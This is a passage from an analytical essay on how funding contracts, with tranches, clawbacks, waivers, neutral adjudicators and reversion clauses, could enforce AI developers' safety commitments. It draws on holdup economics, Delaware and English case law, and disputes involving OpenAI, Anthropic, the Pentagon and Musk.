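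Safety plans change for good reasons too. Suppose a contract requires a developer to run a set of quick biology tests every three months. The developer's models now pass nearly all of them, so its researchers want to switch to a five-month laboratory trial that measures the real danger better. Under a rigid contract, the developer would lose its tranche if it made this switch. It would probably keep running the old tests, and might not pay for the trial on top of them.

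A developer can describe almost any retreat from a safety commitment as an update to it. Anthropic's wish to avoid rushed work may well have been a good reason to test less often, but a company that only wanted to save money could have given the same reason.

Waiving an outdated condition need not weaken deterrence. If the funder enforces the condition half the time, whether the developer has committed a harmful breach or made a sensible change, the developer gains little by behaving well. If the funder instead excuses nine in ten sensible changes and enforces against nine in ten harmful breaches, the condition is both more flexible and a stronger deterrent.

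Timing can help separate the two. A developer that asks in January to replace a test due in June gives the funder time to consult experts. If it asks in July, after skipping the test and releasing the model, the funder must either accept the release or damage its own investment. A contract could allow early requests and rule out waivers after a release.

### Making waivers harder

#### Giving the decision to someone else

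A safety institute that owned no shares in the developer would not lose $2.2 billion by refusing a waiver. But the funder and the developer could amend the contract to remove the institute, unless the institute was a party with a veto over changes to the safety clause.

Roberts and Sufi explain that in a group of lenders, a simple majority can usually approve a minor waiver, while changes to the interest rate or the collateral often need every lender's consent. A group of investors could similarly require unanimity for changes to a safety condition, and include a charitable foundation with a very small stake. If the foundation owned 0.1% of the developer, a $20 billion fall in the developer's value would cost it only $20 million.

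Adding more investors of the same kind would probably achieve less. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that several creditors find it harder to agree, but Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders had little to do with whether the parties renegotiated a loan. Most of those renegotiations were not rescues, so the finding does not test the theory directly. The finding still suggests that the foundation's different interests would matter more than its extra vote. The foundation or institute would also need the expertise to recognise a sensible change, since it would lose little by refusing everything.

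#### Making enforcement automatic

An automatic rule takes effect unless someone stops it, so the funder does not have to decide to punish anyone. For example, a contract could send a tranche to another recipient on 1 March unless an auditor has certified that the developer met the condition. The interest rate on Enel's bonds rose automatically after the company missed its emissions target.

About 73% of the loans that Roberts and Sufi studied had a pricing grid, which automatically changes the interest rate as the borrower's finances or credit rating change. These grids had little effect on whether the parties renegotiated, but they affected which side had to ask for new terms. When a borrower's finances got worse, the rate went up first, and the borrower then had to seek relief. Similarly, a developer that had already lost its tranche would have to persuade the funder to find new money.

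Automatic rules can penalise a party that was not at fault. Under the August 2025 deal, as described in Intel's filing, some of the government's shares stay in escrow until Intel receives the matching Secure Enclave payments. If any shares are still in escrow when the programme ends, the government gets half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the rest, even if the government was to blame for the missing payments.

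A rule of this kind also cannot prevent a rescue. After the $10 billion had gone elsewhere, the shareholder with the 11% stake could invest another $10 billion to protect its shares, just as the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model pays for the second stage. The shareholder could do this only if it had the money or could borrow it, so a funder that has committed all its cash may be a more credible enforcer than a richer one.

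#### Publishing every waiver

Disclosure alone does not stop renegotiation. Lenders and borrowers changed the terms of their loans even though US rules require listed companies to disclose material changes, which is how Roberts and Sufi could count them. But disclosure would at least let outsiders see how often a funder enforces its conditions. When Amazon paid OpenAI early, outsiders couldn't tell whether Amazon had waived any conditions.

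A contract could require the funder to publish its reasons 30 days before any waiver took effect. This notice would be more useful if someone could challenge the waiver. After Intel published its deal with the government, a shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued its board and the Commerce Department (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, welcomed the suit because Congress seemed unable to challenge such deals. A hearing in the case is due on 10 December 2026. Paisner could sue as a shareholder, but a member of the public who objected to a safety waiver might have no right to sue.

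#### Naming another recipient

Svensson proposes that donors commit aid to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. Waiving the condition for a country that had failed to reform would then visibly take money from one that had done better. Officials could also spend their whole budget without rewarding failure.

A foundation could do the same with $9 billion for three AI developers. Each would get $3 billion if all three met the condition. If one breached it, the other two would get $4.5 billion each, which would give them a reason to report the breach and object to a waiver. Losing the money would also hurt the developer in breach more, because its rivals would receive it.

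However, the rivals might spend the extra $1.5 billion each on building more powerful models faster. They might also falsely accuse a competitor of a breach. If all three breached the condition, the foundation would again have to choose between waiving it and leaving its budget unspent. A safety research organisation outside the group would be a better alternative recipient, if it could use billions of dollars well.

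Redirecting the money to another recipient suits grants better than equity investments. NASA could give Rocketplane's remaining money to Orbital and lose only the $32.1 million it had already spent. An investor that sends its next tranche to a research organisation gets no shares for that money, and still owns shares in the developer it has just punished.

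## Can the funder turn the condition to its own ends?

A funder that owns shares in a developer may be too reluctant to punish a breach. A funder that wants something else from the developer may exaggerate a trivial breach or allege one that never happened. This second problem is a form of holdup, which economists have studied since the 1970s.

### Why sunk investments invite new demands

In 1978 Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian asked why companies sometimes buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to run, so the printer just breaks even. The next best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the printer will accept because every alternative is worse.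 The printer then loses almost $2,000 a day. Klein and his colleagues used the term "appropriable quasi-rent" for the gap between what an asset earns from its present customer and what it would earn from the next best one, which here is $2,000 a day.

An AI developer's chips, staff and data centres can put it in the printer's position. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A developer with large leases may need its next tranche to pay them, so the funder could demand cheaper shares, a board seat or an exclusive cloud contract. A safety condition would give the funder a respectable reason to delay payment while it bargained. The danger is smaller for a developer that can raise the money elsewhere, as Anthropic now can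 on the stock market.

Holdup occurs when one side makes a new demand after the other has committed itself, so hard bargaining before anyone has invested doesn't count. SoftBank made its restructuring condition part of the deal before it paid OpenAI, and biotech firms that were short of money knew they were giving up control when they signed.

Oliver Hart and John Moore's 1988 model of a buyer and a seller helps explain why a contract may not stop a funder from turning a safety condition to its own ends. In the model, both sides invest after signing, then learn what the trade is worth. They cannot describe every possible outcome in advance or commit not to renegotiate. A court can see whether the trade took place but not which side prevented it. Each side therefore expects to lose part of the return on its investment in later bargaining, so both generally invest too little. A safety condition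 could create the same problem if a court could see that the funder hadn't paid but not whether the developer had failed to meet the condition.

Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If a court can verify that the seller delivered, a fairly simple option contract can restore full investment. A condition that an outsider can check therefore protects the developer as well as the funder.

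### How fear of holdup reduces investment

Suppose a developer can build a data centre for $8 billion. It will be worth $10 billion if the next tranche arrives and $3 billion if the developer has to sell it unfinished. Assume the tranche is fairly priced, so the funder neither gains nor loses by paying it. The project should go ahead, because it creates $2 billion of value.

But after the developer has spent the $8 billion, the funder can threaten to withhold the tranche. The two sides then bargain over $7 billion, the difference in value between a finished and an unfinished data centre. If they split it equally, the developer ends up with $6.5 billion, less than it spent. A developer that expects this won't build, even if the funder never intended to make the threat.

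Work that pays off after the tranche date is more exposed to the funder's demands. Suppose the developer can spend $100 million on a product upgrade that earns $130 million before that date, or on tools for monitoring its models that will save it $170 million afterwards. The monitoring tools are the better investment. But if the developer would have to abandon them without the tranche, the funder can demand half of the $170 million. The developer then keeps $85 million and loses $15 million on the tools, whereas it would have made $30 million on the upgrade by the tranche date. So a safety condition that a funder can abuse may push a developer away from long-term safety work.

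Some kinds of safety work are more vulnerable than others. A finished research method that the developer can use without the funder is worth the same whether or not the tranche arrives. Much safety work also benefits the public more than the developer, so developers may neglect it even when they trust their funders completely.

### When the developer has the stronger position

The developer can also hold up the funder. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre for one developer and could recover only $7 billion by renting it to others. The developer can threaten to leave unless the cloud company waives a safety condition, and refusing could cost the cloud company up to $3 billion.

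Klein and his colleagues thought something similar had happened to General Motors. In 1919 the carmaker agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, which protected Fisher's investment in specialised equipment. When demand for closed cars grew, they argued, Fisher exploited the contract by refusing to build plants next to General Motors' own, and General Motors bought the company outright in 1926. Ronald Coase and other economists later examined the records and disputed this account, but the reasoning still applies to AI contracts. A developer whose tranche the funder can almost never withhold is protected against holdup but has much less reason to keep its safety promises.

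### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's threat to cancel former employees' equity shows how the holder of a clawback can use it for an unrelated purpose. OpenAI paid staff partly in equity units, which they earned over several years. By the time employees left, they had already done the work that earned them these units.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company or risk losing their vested units. The ban also covered mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

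Piper then published several of the documents. One letter told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when a former employee asked for more time to review them. Papers for the company that held the equity gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' units or keep them out of share sales. Because OpenAI was private, these sales were the main way for staff to turn their units into cash.

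Altman said he hadn't known about the clause. Vox found his signature on the holding company's papers, dated April 2023, and another senior executive's signature on the exit letter. This shows that the threat was part of the company's formal documents and not improvised by junior staff, though it doesn't prove that Altman had read the relevant terms.

Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. The threat apparently worked without being carried out, so counting how often a funder uses a clawback may badly understate its effect.

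### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used the prospect of lost business to press Anthropic to drop two limits on how its model could be used. The department was acting as a customer in this dispute and did not ask for any money back, so this was not a clawback. A government that funded a developer could apply the same pressure.

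The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon nonetheless gave the company a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

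Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company accepted that the military makes military decisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's behaviour. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation, which he said raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Anthropic replied that it had not objected to that use and could not reach or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

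Both sides could therefore see themselves as victims of holdup. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says Claude was "extensively deployed" in national security agencies for critical work, so the Pentagon had reason to worry about depending on a supplier that might refuse a request. But the two limits were in place before the Pentagon became dependent, and Anthropic's offer to help it leave weakens the comparison to holdup. Anthropic, in turn, had already built special models for the Pentagon when the Pentagon asked for new terms.

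On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

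The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the designation as covering only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Even so, Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the agreement's maximum value of $200 million. The Pentagon's leverage came from its power over Anthropic's other customers, since losing the agreement alone would have been a small penalty.

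#### Where the litigation stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. The administration appealed, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, set aside one designation and permanently blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a chance to respond first. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

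On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law more broadly, so that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. The majority held that Anthropic's control over how it trains each new version was enough to make it one. It also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

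On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said it would probably agree to a rehearing. The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain remains in force.

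### Protections and what they cost

A developer will want protection against a funder that behaves like this. To see what protection does to deterrence, let e be the chance that a developer that complies loses the money anyway, through error or abuse. The condition deters a breach when

(q × r − e) × L ≥ B.

In the earlier example, q × r was 0.3, e was 0.1 and B was $4 billion, so the funder needed $20 billion at stake. A protection strengthens deterrence only if it reduces e by more than it reduces q × r. A protection that doesn't strengthen deterrence may still be worth having, because the developer might refuse to sign without it.

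#### Narrow triggers

A trigger that specifies the model, the tests and the deadline gives the funder fewer pretexts, but it also misses some real breaches. Suppose a narrower trigger cuts e to 0.02. If q × r falls to 0.25, the funder needs only about $17.4 billion at stake, less than with the broader trigger. If more breaches escape the wording and q × r falls to 0.2, the funder needs $22.2 billion, and deterrence is weaker than with the broader trigger.

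#### Neutral adjudicators

An expert who gains nothing from the decision can stop a funder from inventing a breach. Naming such an expert in the contract matters most when the funder is a government, because courts may defer to it. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supply during a war.

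But the adjudicator needs time to examine evidence, and someone has to hold the money meanwhile. If the developer gets it, it may spend it before losing the case. If the money stays in escrow, a false accusation can be a form of holdup, since a developer with $3 billion of bills due that month might give in rather than wait. The contract could release enough to pay existing bills and charge the funder for accusations made in bad faith. However, the first term would also give cash to a developer that really is in breach, and the second would make an honest funder hesitate to accuse it.

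#### Notice and time to cure

Advance notice lets a developer correct a mistake or show that the funder is wrong. NASA gave Rocketplane Kistler 30 days' notice. A notice period works well for a late report, but a developer that had released a model early could use the 30 days to finish its tests while the model was on sale. In the earlier example, where each month of early release was worth $2 billion, 30 days' notice would be worth about that much to a developer in breach. A contract could therefore allow time to submit missed paperwork but let the funder freeze payment immediately after a release.

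The funder may then claim that every case is urgent. Lin found that the Pentagon had shown no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. It held that skipping the earlier notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later made its case and lost. A later hearing may be of little use to a company that has already lost customers.

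A duty to try milder measures first has a similar weakness. One of the two laws allowed exclusion only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The Pentagon stated in its letter that they weren't, but Lin found nothing in its records about which measures it had considered. A contract could make the funder list the measures it considered and explain why each would fail. The D.C. Circuit's majority, applying the other law, saw a legitimate reason for a "clean break" because examining every use of Claude by every contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. A funder facing an imminent release could make the same argument.

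#### Limits on the price of a waiver

A funder has less reason to invent a breach if it can't profit from forgiving one. The contract could limit what the funder may ask for in return to safety measures, such as extra tests or a later release, and rule out cheaper shares, board seats and commercial contracts. The two sides could still hide a concession in a separate deal, so they would have to disclose any other agreements between them to the adjudicator.

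This limit can also weaken enforcement. Suppose withholding a tranche would reduce the value of the funder's existing shares by $1 billion, so the funder prefers to waive the condition. Charging the developer $200 million for the waiver would still penalise the breach, but if the funder can't charge anything and no extra test would help, it may waive the condition without any penalty. The developer could instead pay the $200 million to an independent research organisation, which would preserve the penalty without rewarding the funder.

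#### Protecting staff who report breaches

Exit agreements like OpenAI's can lower q, the chance of establishing a breach. A funder could require the developer to certify that no employment or exit agreement stops staff from talking to the adjudicator, and to treat retaliation as a separate breach. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to government authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not protect staff for telling a private funder that the developer has broken a contract.

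Reports should probably go to the adjudicator first. Google and Amazon fund Anthropic and also develop their own AI models, so a report sent straight to a funder could give a competitor confidential information or a pretext for new demands. The adjudicator would also have to screen out mistaken and malicious reports. This step would protect the developer from abuse, but the funder might not learn of a breach until the model was on sale.

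## Would a court enforce a safety clawback or reversion clause?

A funder that learns of a breach also needs a legal right to act on it. Suppose a foundation promises a developer a $10 billion grant, and the developer agrees to finish certain safety tests before releasing a model. A tranche makes the tests a condition of payment, while a clawback creates a debt if the developer releases the model before finishing them. If the foundation supplies a licence to a patented security method instead of cash, a reversion clause can end the licence.

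A condition is usually the easiest of these to enforce, because the foundation can withhold the money without going to court and the developer has to sue to get it.

### Conditions of payment

Delaware law matters most here. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Amazon's funding letter to OpenAI sends disputes to a Delaware court.

In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, six former partners sued a financial firm for payments it had withheld. Proskauer explains that the partnership agreement let the firm withhold payments from a departing partner's capital account if the partner competed with it. The lower court reviewed the clause as if it banned competition and refused to enforce it as unreasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2024. According to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement*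 (2024), it held that the clause was neither a ban on competing nor a fixed sum of damages, so judges did not need to ask whether it was reasonable. Partners could still compete, but the firm then owed them no further payments.

The court's reasons would also favour a funder. Quinn Emanuel reports that the judges wanted to hold the partners to a bargain they had benefited from while at the firm. The court also treated enforcing "the voluntary agreements of sophisticated parties" as a matter of public policy, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Supreme Court Enforces Forfeiture for Competition Provision in Partnership Agreement*. An AI developer with its own lawyers is at least as sophisticated as a departing partner.

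The ruling relied partly on a statute that covers only limited partnerships. But in December 2024, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, the same court extended the ruling to share awards at an ordinary company. The company wanted a former manager to hand over the proceeds of shares he had already sold, so the extension supports clawbacks as well as withholding unpaid money. Neither case involved a safety condition.

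A Delaware judge can still excuse a missed condition if it was not a material part of the deal and enforcing it would make one side lose far too much. The Delaware Supreme Court said so in *Thompson Street v. Sonova* (2025), a dispute about a notice that a buyer had to send to claim money in escrow. A developer that filed a test report two days late could use this argument to claim its $10 billion, but one that skipped the tests probably could not, especially if the contract described them as essential.

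A funder also can't rely on the failure of a condition if it caused that failure. In 2021 a Delaware judge ordered a private equity firm to complete its purchase of a cake-decorating company, because the firm had contributed to the collapse of the loan the deal depended on. A funder that kept the auditor away from the tests could lose for the same reason.

### Debts owed after a breach

Courts in Delaware and England will not enforce a penalty, a sum whose main purpose is to punish a breach. A Delaware court broadly asks whether the loss from a breach was hard to predict when the parties signed, and whether the agreed sum was reasonable. The harm from an untested model is hard to predict, but most of it would fall on the public, so a developer could argue that the foundation itself had lost very little.

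English courts treat a clause as a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. The UK Supreme Court set this test in November 2015, replacing one that asked whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2015).

In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided two cases together. In the first, Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group in the Middle East, to be paid for in instalments, and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose any remaining instalments, up to about $44 million, and the buyer could purchase his remaining shares at a price that excluded the group's goodwill. In the second, a driver owed £85 for overstaying in a free car park. The company that ran the car park had lost nothing from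 the overstay, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces.

CMS reports that the court upheld the disputed clauses in both cases. The parking case is the more useful precedent for a foundation, because it shows that a party can have a legitimate interest in deterring a breach that costs it no money. Clifford Chance (2015) reports that the court also said that when well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiate a contract, judges should start by presuming that the parties know best what is legitimate.

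Mondaq notes that the judges refused to abolish the penalty rule or extend it to clauses that take effect without a breach. Lawyers therefore have a reason to word the same deal so that the financial consequence doesn't depend on a breach. A clause saying "The developer promises to finish the tests, and must pay $10 billion if it does not" may fall under the rule, while "The grant is $10 billion if the developer finishes the tests, and nothing otherwise" probably doesn't. English judges look at the substance of a clause as well as its wording, so a lawyer can't escape the rule just by leaving out the word "breach".

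The sum also has to be reasonable for each breach that triggers it. Requiring a developer to repay a $10 billion grant after an untested release looks defensible, since the foundation paid for tests and did not get them. Requiring the same repayment because a report was a day late looks more like a punishment, as would charging an extra $5 billion on top of the grant for any breach. In the earlier worked example, a single large threshold was the cheapest way to deter small breaches. The penalty rule makes that approach riskier for a clawback than for a tranche.

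### Proving that safeguards were inadequate

A judge could find a contractual promise of "adequate safeguards" too vague to enforce. Suppose the developer releases a model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests. The developer's experts testify that no rival does better. The funder's experts reply that a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Both may be right, and the contract doesn't specify which fact determines whether the safeguards are adequate.

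Vague wording most hurts the side that has to prove its case. A funder suing to recover money has to prove the breach, while a developer suing for an unpaid tranche would usually have to prove that it met the condition. But Delaware judges have sometimes put the burden on a buyer who refused to complete a merger, so a careful drafter would specify in the contract who has to prove what. If payment depends instead on a certificate from a named expert, the judge mainly has to check whether the expert issued one.

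### Money already spent

A developer that has spent the money must still repay it under a clawback, and could borrow or sell shares to do so unless it was insolvent. Suppose a developer fails with $80 billion of assets. Lenders with collateral take the first $60 billion. The remaining $20 billion goes to ordinary creditors, who are owed $100 billion in total, including $10 billion owed to the foundation. Each ordinary creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar, so the foundation recovers $2 billion, and f in the incentive condition for clawbacks is 0.2.

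A funder can ask for collateral, but the developer's chips will often already be pledged to the lenders that financed them. A clawback is more likely to hold up if it is triggered by the safety breach rather than by insolvency, because American bankruptcy law generally overrides terms that take property from a company because it has gone bankrupt, and English law has a similar rule. A lender that hasn't yet paid out the money is better protected, since a bankrupt company in the United States can't force it to go on lending.

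Equity investors rank behind all creditors. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), venture capital investors had a contractual right to make a software company buy back their shares, and the company owed them about $67 million. The contract limited repurchases to funds "legally available", and the investors had received only about $4 million. The Delaware court refused to order the company to pay the rest because paying would have endangered its business. An investor that tried to sell its shares back to a developer after a safety breach could face the same obstacle.

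### Gifts with conditions

A donor cannot normally take back a charitable gift just because the charity misuses it, unless the donor reserved that right. The donor can also specify that the money goes to another recipient if it is misused. Without either provision, a court is more likely to order the charity to follow the gift's terms or to redirect the money to a similar purpose.

In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The endowment would pass to another medical school in California if UCLA broke the conditions. The donor sued, claiming that UCLA had not appointed anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the state's attorney general could sue, but the California court rejected that argument.

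*Robertson v. Princeton* shows how long such a dispute can last. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton $35 million for graduate training for careers in government, especially in international affairs. Their children sued in 2002, arguing that the university had spent the money on other things and that too few graduates had entered government. The parties settled in December 2008, shortly before the trial, when the endowment had grown to roughly $900 million. Princeton kept the endowment but agreed to pay $40 million towards the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new foundation for the original purpose.

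The family got about a tenth of the endowment after six years, and no judge decided whether Princeton had broken the terms, which it always denied. The gift's purpose was broad enough that both sides could defend their reading of it, and a gift "for the safe development of AI" would have the same problem.

### March-in rights

The US government has a power close to reversion over inventions it funds. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can own patents on inventions they make with federal money. But the funding agency can "march in" and make the owner license the invention to someone else. It can do this if, for example, the owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use or isn't reasonably meeting a health or safety need.

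No agency is known to have used this power in the 45 years to the end of 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has turned down several petitions to use it. In 2004 it refused to act after the drug company Abbott raised the price of an HIV drug roughly fivefold, and in 2023 it refused a petition about the prostate cancer drug Xtandi. In NIH's view, high prices alone did not justify using the power when patients could get the drugs. The procedure is also slow, and on some grounds the order can't take effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals.

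The power may still have influenced companies that wanted to avoid a petition, though this effect is hard to measure. The government can also use it to extract concessions. In August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened to use it against Harvard during the administration's wider dispute with the university.

The government has enforced a narrower right, which lets it claim ownership of an invention made with federal money if the contractor doesn't report it as required. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), a federal appeals court let the government take a company's gas mask patent because the company had not reported the invention in the way its Army contract required. Officials could establish that failure from the paperwork, whereas marching in requires a judgement about the public interest that the owner will contest. An AI funder would probably also find it easier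 to act on a missing report than on an unsafe model.

### What could return to the funder

Access to computing power is the easiest thing to take back. A cloud company can cut off a developer that breaches a safety condition, because the chips are in the company's data centre. But the developer keeps any model it has already trained and copied elsewhere.

Shares and votes also exist mainly as entries in legal records, so a contract can transfer them. A developer could place 2% of its shares in escrow, to go to a charity if it breached its safety commitments. If the company were worth $1 trillion, its other shareholders would lose $20 billion. Delaware law lets a company's charter make voting rights depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named person. A special share could therefore gain the power to appoint most of the directors once an expert had certified a serious breach. The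 new directors could stop the next release, but they couldn't recall a model that the public had already downloaded.

A licence is hard to take back completely. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who breaks a condition of a copyright licence can be liable for infringement as well as breach of contract, so the owner can ask a judge to stop the use. But after a year of using a licensed training method, a developer's engineers will have learned which variations work. They can't return that knowledge, and some will have taken it to other companies.

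Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, pose a similar problem. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer can hand over one copy and keep another, and an inspector can't prove that no others exist. The developer may also have used the model to write training data for a successor, which would retain some of the model's abilities after every copy of the original was gone.

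Courts and regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Such an order can keep a company from openly selling a product, which may be a sufficient penalty in many cases, but it does much less to contain a dangerous model that someone has already copied.

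### Musk's attempt to enforce a mission

Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it. English law lets the parties give that right to a named outsider, and American courts allow some outsiders to sue if the contract was meant to benefit them. Amazon and OpenAI ruled this out in their funding letter. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI showed that donors to a charity are in a different position.

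Musk gave about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, partly as rent for its offices. He sued in August 2024, arguing that he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had given the money without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

It was unclear at first whether Musk could sue at all. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers treated his right to sue as depending on whether his donations had created a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a non-profit from becoming a for-profit company. The judge's January 2026 order, published as FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, favoured Musk on this point. It held that a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce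 it under California law, even if the money passed through an intermediary. Most of Musk's money had gone through funds that legally owned it, and he could only advise them on where to send it.

The order left open whether Musk had attached any terms to his gifts. He relied on emails and his own testimony, and OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption did not mention an agreement with him. Some of his best evidence came from private notes that he obtained only by suing. In them, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017 that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit. A signed gift agreement would have settled much of this before the first payment.

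The trial ended on 18 May 2026, when the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, Fortune (2026) reports. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder (2026) reports. The judge suggested that he would struggle to win, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings about what someone knew and when. The appeals court had not ruled by July, when Musk won an order that could let the trial court consider his separate antitrust claims (Swift and Wilts, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, 2026).

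The time limit for suing is especially dangerous when a promise erodes gradually. The Daily Journal reports that although OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. If a developer weakens its safety policy in small steps, a funder that sues after the first step is suing over a breach that looks trivial, but by the fifth it may be too late to sue. A written contract can help, because Delaware lets the parties to a contract worth at least $100,000 set a time limit of up to 20 years.

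If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay OpenAI's non-profit up to $150 billion, almost 4,000 times what he had donated. That would be a large L even for a leading developer. But Atkins (2026) reports in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* that the judge had doubted before the trial whether she had the authority to grant what he wanted. Musk, the world's richest man, could pay for a long case, which few donors who cared only about the mission could have afforded. But he also ran a competing developer, xAI, which gave OpenAI a reason to question his motives.

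### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Public officials don't share Musk's difficulty in proving that they may sue. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware non-profit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, and $20 billion from SoftBank and its co-investors depended on that restructuring. The two attorneys general used this leverage to obtain written undertakings in October 2025.

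OpenAI's non-profit can still appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds some means of enforcement. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the for-profit company's mission or control, and must pay for experts to help the attorney general review it. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. This makes the commitments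 more binding than a safety framework that a developer can rewrite alone.

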